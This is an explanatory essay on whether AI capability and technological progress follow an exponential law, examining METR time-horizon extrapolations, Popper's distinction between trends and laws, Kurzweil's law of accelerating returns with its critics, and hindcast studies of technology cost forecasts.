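# Is there a law of exponential technological progress? The evidence behind extrapolating AI capability growth

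## Trends, tested regularities and laws

Trend extrapolation is a method of technological forecasting in which a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of some quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a solar panel, and extends it to predict future values. When a quantity has grown by a steady percentage each year for a long time, people often call the pattern a law and expect it to continue. Many AI forecasts use this method, and their worth depends on whether the fitted curve describes only the years up to now or a relation that holds generally.

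### Five thousand times GPT-4

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced AI would be less dangerous in an economy that does not pursue endless growth. To show how fast the technology is moving, it uses the simplest form of extrapolation, projecting AI capability to the end of 2030 on a curve that doubles about every seven months. On that curve, AI in 2030 is roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, released in August 2025. The paper argues that people tend to expect linear change and so underestimate what is coming. Its one caveat is that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

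"Capable" here refers only to a model's time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. O'Neill and colleagues divided each model's time horizon by GPT-4's, took logarithms, and fitted a straight line to the ten models whose names contain "gpt", out of 32 on METR's list. "5,000 times more capable" therefore means that the tasks a model can usually finish would take a person 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 can usually finish.

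The projection uses the formula for exponential growth, which is growth by a constant factor in each equal period:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

Here h0 is the starting value, t is the time elapsed, and T is the doubling time. A factor of 5,000 is about 12.3 doublings, which take 86 months at seven months each. Counted from GPT-4's release, that period ends in the spring of 2030.

Because T is in the exponent, a modest change in it makes a large difference to a long forecast.

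| Doubling time | Growth after 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 10.8 times | 116 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

After one year the seven-month and four-month curves differ by a factor of 2.4, and after four years by a factor of 35. A four-month doubling time is plausible. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, but 143 days, or 4.7 months, using only models from 2024. On a separate set of coding problems, SWE-bench Verified, it found about 70 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated all but the earliest models on a revised set of tasks, puts the doubling time over the whole series at 196 days, compared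 with the original 207. Even this 11-day difference raises the projected growth over 86 months by about 64%.

Even a single fit leaves a wide range of growth estimates. O'Neill and colleagues report a doubling time of 6.8 months across all 32 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.0 to 7.8 months. Over 86 months, the ends of that interval give growth of about 20,600 times and 2,100 times. This roughly tenfold difference reflects statistical error alone and doesn't include uncertainty about whether the trend will continue.

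The same uncertainty has a much smaller effect on a forecast of when a given level will be reached. Solving the formula for t gives t = T × log2(h/h0), so an error in T changes t only in proportion. With the interval just given, the 5,000-fold level arrives between 74 and 96 months after the start, a spread of less than two years. Kwa and colleagues also forecast a date. "Naively extrapolating", they expect a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but they warn that changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work could make the estimate wrong. That horizon is 6.5 doublings above the 110 minutes of o3, the strongest model in their paper, or about half as many doublings as in the 5,000-fold projection.

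### What a straight line on a logarithmic plot shows

Forecasters usually plot exponential growth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log2 h = log2 h0 + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. Regressing the natural logarithm of the measurements on time and dividing ln 2 by the fitted slope gives an estimate of the doubling time T.

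Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, so it doubled about every 6.3 months. The regression of Kwa and colleagues gives a slightly longer doubling time because it uses all the frontier models and o3 lies above the fitted line.

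A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. On a plot that runs from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, a model that misses the line by a factor of two is off by about a twelfth of the plot's height. A good fit to few points is weak evidence too. One series in O'Neill and colleagues' table tracks the smallest model that can pass a certain score on a knowledge test. It fits an exponential with an R² of 0.96 but has only five points. Their comparison of twelve exponentially growing AI measures started with 298 series. They kept the 158 that an exponential fitted reasonably well, with a positive doubling time and a fairly narrow confidence interval. They disclose this filter, and it makes sense for a table of doubling times. But the table isn't evidence that AI measures in general grow exponentially, because the filter had already excluded any series that shrank or had no clear trend.

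A fixed doubling time describes a process only while its growth rate stays constant. Wyman (2003), a Yale biologist, agrees with another author that world population no longer grows exponentially, so doubling times computed from the current rate alone can give absurd results. He replies that a statistician can also project a doubling time from growth rates that slow down, speed up or vary from year to year. A forecaster who uses a constant rate is therefore choosing one assumption among several.

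### Exponentials, power laws and S-curves

An exponential trend describes how a quantity changes over time, while a power law describes how an output depends on an input. In a power law, y = a × x^b, multiplying the input x by a constant factor multiplies the output y by another constant factor. Doubling x, for example, multiplies y by 2^b. The graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Because the formula doesn't include time, the output changes over time only if the input does.

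An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling K:

y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T))

Long before the inflection point m, this curve is almost the same as an exponential with doubling time T. The percentage by which it falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling K it has reached. When y is a tenth of K, the S-curve is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, where y is half of K, it is 50% below, which is a lag of one doubling. Kwa and colleagues report wide error bars on each model's time horizon, which would hide a 10% gap. Early data can therefore fit an exponential equally well whether a ceiling is near, remote or absent.

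Moore's law and Wright's law illustrate the difference between growth over time and response to an input. Moore's law, an exponential in time, is the observed doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, and the name is also used more generally for any cost that falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, a power law in an input, is the observed fall in unit cost by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The two are hard to tell apart when cumulative production grows exponentially, because it then doubles at regular intervals, and a constant percentage fall per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. Their predictions differ when that growth rate changes. If production stopped, cost would stay constant under Wright's law but keep falling under the generalised Moore's law.

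Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years are related by a power law, even if neither affects the other. In O'Neill and colleagues' data, the training compute of frontier models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) doubled every 5.3 months and the 80% time horizon doubled every 6.8. Dividing 5.3 by 6.8 gives the exponent of their power law, so time horizon rises as training compute to the power 0.78. In the same table, the number of new industrial robots installed in China doubled every 37 months, so time horizon also rises as robot installations to the power 5.4. Read causally, this would mean that each doubling of Chinese robot installations multiplies the length of task that an AI model can do by 43. There are good reasons to think that compute matters, but they must come from outside the curves for compute and time horizon.

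### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher of science Karl Popper took up the general problem in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which he published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. He criticised historicism, the belief that history moves towards a definite end according to laws that a social science could discover. His main example was Marxism. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes, he held that historicist doctrine arose because people mistook trends for laws, and he gave "technical progress" as an example of a trend that anyone can notice.

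His argument begins with the logical difference between laws and trends. A scientific law is universal: if anything is an A, then it is X, at any time and in any place. A trend is a singular statement that a certain quantity grew in a certain place over certain years. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) explains that Popper, following Kant, distinguished strictly universal statements from "numerically universal" ones, which look universal but which he held to be singular. "All the models METR tested from 2019 to 2025 lie near one exponential curve" is numerically universal. A list of those models and their time horizons could replace it without loss, and that list would contain no information about the next model.

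Popper grants, in passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, that one observed instance may suggest a universal law, and that the guess may even be true. But it must then be tested against new instances. The evolution of life and the development of a human society are unique processes, so there are no new instances of them. He remarks that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly.

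For Popper, to explain an event is to deduce it from universal laws and a description of the initial conditions. A thread breaks because threads of that structure break under any weight above one pound, which is the law, and because someone hung two pounds on this one, which is the condition. A trend can be explained in the same way, and it then lasts as long as its conditions do. Popper's example is the accumulation of means of production that Marx described, which we would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He calls the belief in absolute trends, which depend on no conditions, the "central mistake of historicism", and recommends that we keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. The trend in AI capability might disappear if investors stopped paying for larger training runs, or if chips or electricity ran short.

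The same analysis distinguishes the conditional predictions that natural science mostly makes, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from the unconditional prophecies that historicists want, of the form "Y will take place". Science does produce a few unconditional prophecies, such as the dates of eclipses. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that science derives them by combining a conditional prediction with a statement that its conditions hold. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is such a system, since empty space surrounds it and its motions repeat, but modern society is not.

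In a preface quoted in Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper also argued that, if human knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. He limited this conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, which clearly include technical progress. Masrani notes that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, disputed the proof. Even if the argument is sound, it has less force against a growth curve than it may seem to, because what it rules out is predicting the content of a future discovery. Someone can forecast that chips will hold four times as many components in four years without knowing how engineers will achieve it, though the forecast may well fail.

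### What survives the objection

Some critics thought Popper had attacked a position nobody held. A reviewer, in *Historical Laws*, reports often stopping to ask who had actually held the theories that Popper was so efficiently destroying. Hudelson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws, and that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. Those who extrapolate AI trends could make a similar defence. Kwa and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive and list what could upset it. O'Neill and colleagues say that exponential growth is ultimately unsustainable, so they cannot believe in an absolute trend. Their projection still has the form of an unconditional prophecy, because it extends the curve to 2030 without making it depend on the growth of computing resources, which they name as a key driver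 of recent progress.

A trend that depends on conditions can still be useful. Much practical knowledge consists of generalisations that hold ceteris paribus, or other things being equal. A farmer, for example, expects more fertiliser to raise the yield if it rains. Such a generalisation supports a prediction as long as someone checks the condition, and Popper did not deny that observing trends has practical value. The seven-month doubling can also be stated conditionally. If spending on training, the supply of chips and the improvement of training methods keep growing as they did from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon will keep doubling at about the same rate. A reader can dispute each condition separately and check whether it still holds.

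Laws need provisos too, so they differ less sharply from trends than Popper claimed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that scientists can derive a prediction from a law only by adding auxiliary hypotheses, so when the prediction fails, they cannot tell at once whether the law or one of the hypotheses is false. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed there was an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Imre Lakatos, another critic of Popper, argued that they would have kept the theory even if the search had failed. In practice, a law differs from a trend because its conditions are known well enough for others to check them.

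The ceteris paribus reply can excuse any failure. If time horizons stopped growing in 2027, someone could always say that other things had not been equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's later position allows scientists to modify their auxiliary hypotheses, but not solely to escape refutation. Under that standard, a forecaster would have to write down the conditions before the outcome is known. Forecasters who revise a doubling time after every surprise, without explaining what has changed, can fit it to any past data but can't use it to predict future growth.

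Some sceptics object more generally that past observations never logically guarantee the next one, which philosophers call the problem of induction. This is true, but it applies equally to a seven-month doubling, Newton's mechanics and the breaking strength of thread, so it cannot show that one prediction is worse than another. It also applies to the sceptics' own forecasts, since anyone who expects AI progress to slow because earlier technologies slowed is reasoning from past cases to a future one. Pointing out that every exponential must end does not establish when this one will.

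An extrapolation is more reliable when the curve has predicted measurements that weren't used to fit it, when the conditions it depends on are known, and when it doesn't go far past the data. A forecast of one further doubling depends on the conditions of recent years lasting about seven more months. The 5,000-fold forecast, which started from models that METR had measured up to November 2025, depends on them lasting five more years.

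### Experiment and the calendar

An experimenter can test how a model's error depends on training compute by training a small, a medium and a large model on the same data with the same method, and measuring the error of each. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment. If the errors fall on a curve, researchers can use it to predict the error of a larger model, then build that model to check the prediction. Because the experimenter chooses the amount of compute and holds the rest fixed, a change in error is a response to compute. The resulting relation is between compute and error, and does not include time as a variable.

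Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of time horizon on release date, so the slope of their line combines the effects of everything that changed in AI between 2019 and 2025: compute, data, training methods, money and the number of people at work. Release date is a proxy for these causes, which happened to change together. Other things changed with them, such as the number of robots in China. Researchers can't test the effect of time by experiment, because they can't assign a model to 2031 or rerun 2019 to 2025 with spending held flat.

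Claims about growth over time can therefore be supported only by observation. Astronomers cannot experiment on planets either, and their predictions are among the best in science, but they have watched thousands of eclipses, while AI has had a single history. An analyst can still run an out-of-sample test by fitting a curve to part of that history and comparing it with the rest. Kwa and colleagues did a version of this in reverse. They took the trend from 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks they had added for older models, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This is evidence that the longer trend is not an artefact of those tasks. It cannot show that the causes behind the trend will persist, because both periods belong to the same run of rising investment.

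Popper's recipe suggests a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Experiments can supply the conditional part of a forecast, which is how much error falls for a given increase in compute. Forecasters must then use observation and judgement to estimate how much compute people will buy in 2030. The forecast is no more certain than the weaker of these two parts, but separating them makes it clear which part is weaker.

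Three terms mark how much support a statement about growth has:

- A **trend** is a pattern in past data over time, with no claim about why it holds or when it would stop.
- A **tested regularity** is a relation that has predicted data not used to find it, within a stated range of conditions. The evidence may come from experiments or from held-back observations, and outside the stated range the relation is a conjecture.
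- A **law** is a general statement that holds whenever its stated conditions hold, and not only over one stretch of history.

Under these definitions, the name "Moore's law" does not determine whether the statement is a trend, a tested regularity or a law. A curve over time is more than a trend only if it predicts later data. The curve behind the 5,000-fold figure is a trend in the time horizons of ten models.

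## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who led development of the first software to read print in any typeface, is the best-known advocate of the view that technological progress accelerates according to a law. He put the idea forward in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it more fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) contains the law, a mathematical model of it and dated forecasts.

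Kurzweil argues that most forecasters go wrong by assuming that progress will continue at its present rate. In his view, the rate doubles about every ten years, so the 21st century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, while a smooth doubling gives about 15,000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his work, quotes his forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He calls the second event the Singularity.

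In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite. An exponential curve has no such point, and Kurzweil accepts that growth rates will stay finite. His 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. His date of 2045 is therefore a judgement about when the curve will be high enough to transform human life, not a feature of the curve itself.

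### How progress feeds on itself

According to Kurzweil, evolution works by positive feedback, because the methods from one stage help create the next. Engineers, for example, use faster computers to design still faster ones. Investment provides a second feedback, since it grows as a technology becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, where he sees the same acceleration. The first steps of life took billions of years, major changes in the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* developed in hundreds of thousands.

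For computing, he turns this idea into a model with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate in proportion to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W, and a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then multiplies V in the second equation by N, the spending on computation, which also grows exponentially. Now the growth rate of W rises exponentially too, and he calls the result double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential, but the equations do lead to one.)

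This conclusion follows only if a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Suppose discoveries become harder, so that new knowledge rises only with the square root of computing power. W then grows as the square of time if spending is constant, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If new knowledge rose with the square of computing power, W would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil fits his model to figures for V alone, so the fit cannot confirm his equation for W.

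### Computation per dollar since 1900

The figures for V come from 49 famous calculators and computers that span the 20th century. For each machine, Kurzweil plots the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. On a logarithmic axis, the points curve upwards. He gives doubling times of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year around 2000.

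The machines belong to five successive hardware technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. Kurzweil accepts that each technology, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that engineers move to a new paradigm when the old one nears its limits, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm.

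He also gives a formula for the fitted curve:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table works out what it implies.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 10^58 | 4 months |

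Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and that of the whole human race at 2 × 10^26. From these estimates, he forecasts that $1,000 will buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. The second forecast depends heavily on growth accelerating. If growth had continued at its rate in the year 2000, $1,000 would buy about 30,000 times less computing in 2049 than the formula gives.

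The choice of machines also affects the curve. The early ones include census and wartime code-breaking equipment, while the late ones are mass-produced personal computers, so some of the fall in cost reflects the growth of the market. Choosing typical machines by the same rule each year might give a different slope.

Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, disputes Moore's law, the best-known part of the record. In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild, observed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had doubled every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years and the quantity to the number of components on the most complex chips. Later writers quoted 18 months, first for the number of transistors, then for processor power, and then for computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was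 never valid, and that it became popular partly because people could choose a version and the data to suit it. He finds some of this looseness in Moore's own 1975 paper, which bases its calculation on a chip of 64,000 components but gives as its example a device that held 16,384 bits.

Kurzweil answered Tuomi in 2003 by defending exponential growth in price-performance. He had already preferred this measure to transistor counts in 2001 because it reflects every kind of improvement in computer design. His defense answers part of the objection, since a quantity that doubles every two years instead of every 18 months still grows exponentially. But after 20 years, forecasts based on these two doubling times differ tenfold, so a test of the law must specify the quantity and the doubling time beforehand.

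### Modis on S-curves and ceilings

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, accepts that computing has grown exponentially but denies that this supports a law. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he objects that Kurzweil presents R² as evidence of the quality of his exponential fits. A high R² shows that the data and the curve rise together, but a different curve may have an equally high R².

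Kurzweil drew US gross domestic product (GDP) as an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, compared an exponential with an S-curve for this series using chi-square, which measures how far the data fall from a curve relative to their expected error. The S-curve fit better, scoring 1,112 against the exponential's 3,250 (lower is better), but it also has an extra parameter to adjust. Neither curve fit well, since a good fit scores roughly the number of data points, and there were only about eighty yearly GDP figures.

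Modis goes further and holds that all natural growth follows S-curves, because it depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly at first and then run short of grass. Kurzweil often says that technologies are approaching the "knee" of the exponential, where growth becomes explosive. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves with the scale of the plot. An S-curve, however, visibly departs from its exponential at about 13% of its ceiling. If Kurzweil's knee is really this point, Modis concludes, only about sevenfold growth remains.

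The sevenfold figure depends on the assumption that we are now at that point on the curve, and Modis underestimated the ceiling for internet use. He wrote that use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would level off at 33% within ten years, at least for a time. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, and the International Telecommunication Union put the worldwide share at about two thirds in 2024.

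Kurzweil answers the general objection about S-curves by saying that new paradigms replace old ones. Modis (2011) grants in *there will be no singularity extended* that one S-curve can follow another, but says that slow periods separate them. In the 2012 chapter he adds that the whole series follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that growth must end eventually, but puts the limits set by matter and energy beyond this century. Those limits leave room for more growth, but they do not guarantee that engineers will find the next paradigm in time. Modis has no independent measurement of the larger curve's ceiling.

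### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's law is about technology in general, so he needs evidence from outside computing. He offers charts of DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the number of internet hosts. Critics object that he selected technologies that were growing fast. The cruising speed of airliners, for example, has hardly changed since the 1960s.

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of milestone lists that run from the early universe to the internet. On a log-log graph, he plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends were real or just "connect-the-dots" through an arbitrary selection of events.

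Selection alone can produce the pattern. Suppose that one important event has happened every hundred years for the last 25,600 years, with no acceleration. A historian who remembers recent events in more detail keeps only those that happened 100, 200, 400, 800 years ago, and so on.

| Event kept (years ago) | Years to the next event kept | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 25,600 | 12,800 | 127 |
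| 12,800 | 6,400 | 63 |
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 31 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 15 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 7 |
| 800 | 400 | 3 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

On this list, the time from each event to the next is half the event's distance from the present, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The apparent rate of events is 2/x per year, where x is the number of years before the present. Events therefore seem to come 128 times as often at the end of the list as at the beginning.

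Kurzweil's data give almost the same formula. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one of the lists and found a rate of 2.054/(2029 − year), with an R² of 0.999. This curve is a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, becomes infinite at a definite date, so the milestones do not follow the exponential pattern Kurzweil claims. Korotayev does not expect infinite progress in 2029 and thinks the pace of change will more likely begin to slow after that date.

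The constructed example shows that a steady history and an accelerating one can produce the same chart, so the chart cannot be used to tell them apart. History may still have accelerated, but a fair test would need a rule for counting milestones that works the same way for old and recent events.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that fifteen independent sources give the same pattern. Modis, who collected the data, says they were not independent. One of his fourteen lists consisted of his own guesses, and he had supplied all the dates for another. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil added, was an average of thirteen of the others. Even fifteen independent lists would not show that the pattern is real if all the compilers knew more about recent events than about distant ones.

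Modis later checked the lists against new events. In an update to his *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His own S-curve predicts the next one around 2033. This resembles an out-of-sample test, but Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might choose the smartphone, or advances in neural networks after 2012.

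### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT's *Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the mechanism behind the law. They argued that human-level AI would need software based on a scientific understanding of human thought, as well as faster hardware. They said that such research meets a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to take the next step. In Kurzweil's model, this would mean that the same amount of computing adds less and less knowledge, as in the square-root case above.

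Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which reliably describe a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. To show that software also improves, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the genome that specifies it contains a modest amount of information.

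The comparison with thermodynamics is weak, because nobody can rerun the history of technology. The planning problem is better evidence, though it is a single, favourable case. AI has since developed in a way that neither side described. Kurzweil thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling route to intelligent software, while Allen and Greaves thought AI would have to wait for a science of cognition. Researchers have instead built capable language models by training neural networks on very large amounts of text, without a detailed account of how the brain works. This counts against the particular brake Allen and Greaves described, but leaves open whether research in general gets harder as it advances.

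### How the dated predictions turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so claimed a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to rate the book's predictions for the same year, and their ratings were much more mixed. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half of them simply false.

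The scorers disagree largely because the wording leaves them much to interpret. For instance, the 2001 essay predicts that by the second decade of the century computers will read on their own and understand what they read. One scorer might count the language models of the late 2010s as a success, while another might deny that they understood anything. Scorers must also decide whether a technology has to be in common use or only has to exist, and how late it can arrive and still count. Even a good score would be weak support for the law, because many of the predictions would also come true if technology improved at a steady rate.

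Kurzweil's numerical forecasts are easier to check. He expected a supercomputer to match his estimate for the human brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010. The fastest machine on the Top500 list of November 2010 reached about 2.6 × 10^15 on the standard test, about an eighth of what he forecast. The first machine to exceed his figure appeared in 2013, about three years later than he expected.

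The acceleration in computing per dollar can also be checked roughly. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10^13 standard 32-bit operations per second, and about 7 × 10^14 in the eight-bit arithmetic that neural networks can use. Kurzweil's formula gives 10^16 for 2023. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card implies a doubling time of about 18 months for 32-bit operations and 15 months for eight-bit operations. The formula predicts a doubling time of 14 months in 2000, falling to 11 by 2023. One product is a crude test, and a graphics card is not a whole computer, but by either measure growth continued without speeding up.

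Computing per dollar grew exponentially through the 20th century, across several changes of hardware, and continued to do so after Kurzweil published his essay. The double exponential fits the 20th-century machines he chose, but the later check does not support it. His general law, that technological progress as a whole accelerates because each stage helps to build the next, has had no independent test. The milestone lists are the only measure of progress in general, and Kurzweil infers the feedback from the same growth he uses it to explain. He also sets no deadline for a new paradigm to replace an exhausted one, so even a long stall would not count against the law.

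## How well past technology trends predicted later data

Researchers have often tested the claim that the cost of a particular technology will keep falling at its past rate, which is narrower than Kurzweil's claim. Overlapping teams from the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford tested it on the price histories of more than fifty technologies, from transistors to beer. Their results are the strongest statistical evidence for extrapolation.

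### How a hindcast works

In a hindcast, a researcher makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then compares it with later data. Suppose a product cost $100 in 1990 and $60 in 1995. Using only these data, the researcher computes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, which is (ln 60 − ln 100)/5, or about −0.10. Extending that rate for five more years gives a forecast of $36 for 2000. If the true cost in 2000 was $45, the error is ln(45/36), or about 0.22. With logarithms, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor have errors of the same size.

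The researcher then moves the starting date to 1996, repeats the exercise, and continues year by year until the data run out. If each forecast uses the latest six years of data, a 20-year series yields 105 forecasts, for 1 to 14 years ahead. These forecasts overlap, so one price shock can cause errors in many of them, and the 105 errors are much weaker evidence than 105 independent tests.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

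In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas for the cost of a technology. Their data covered the inflation-adjusted unit cost and production of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each starting year, they fitted every formula to all the earlier data and forecast the remaining years.

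| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
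| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

A formula that fits past data well can still predict later data badly. The Nordhaus formula fitted the earlier years well but predicted the later ones so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. Because its two explanatory variables rise together, it could fit chance variations in a short data series, and those variations did not recur in later years.

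The remaining formulas performed about equally well. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's progress has been than from choosing the best formula.

Errors also grew with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 2.5% a year, which is not the percentage by which a forecast misses the cost. Their forecast for electricity from home solar systems, based on data up to 2009, shows the growth more clearly. They expected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The central forecast falls by two thirds over those ten years, but the upper end of the range hardly changes.

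### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K.

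The random walk model treats the effect of a shock as permanent, so its forecasts start from the latest price. In the mid-2000s, for example, a silicon shortage pushed solar prices above their trend. Someone using a fitted trend line would have expected the next price to fall back to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest price made forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

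To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and add τ times this estimate, μ̂, to the latest value of y. The error then has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The shocks still to come are independent and each has variance K², so together they contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast repeats any mistake in the drift every year, which multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives:

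error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks and grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. When the horizon is longer than the record used to estimate the drift (τ > m), error in the estimated drift contributes more than the shocks do, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. A forecaster must also estimate K from the same few changes. This makes the expected squared error (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large in units of the estimated K as in units of the true K, or twice as large when m is 5.

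Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with m set at 5, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The model could account for this if part of each shock carries over into the following year:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The shocks v are independent, and θ sets how much of each one carries over. K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The error variance becomes:

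K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

When θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. To test whether chance could explain the remaining differences, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same structure as the real one and ran the same hindcasts on them. The differences were consistent with chance when θ was 0.63, but clearly not when it was zero.

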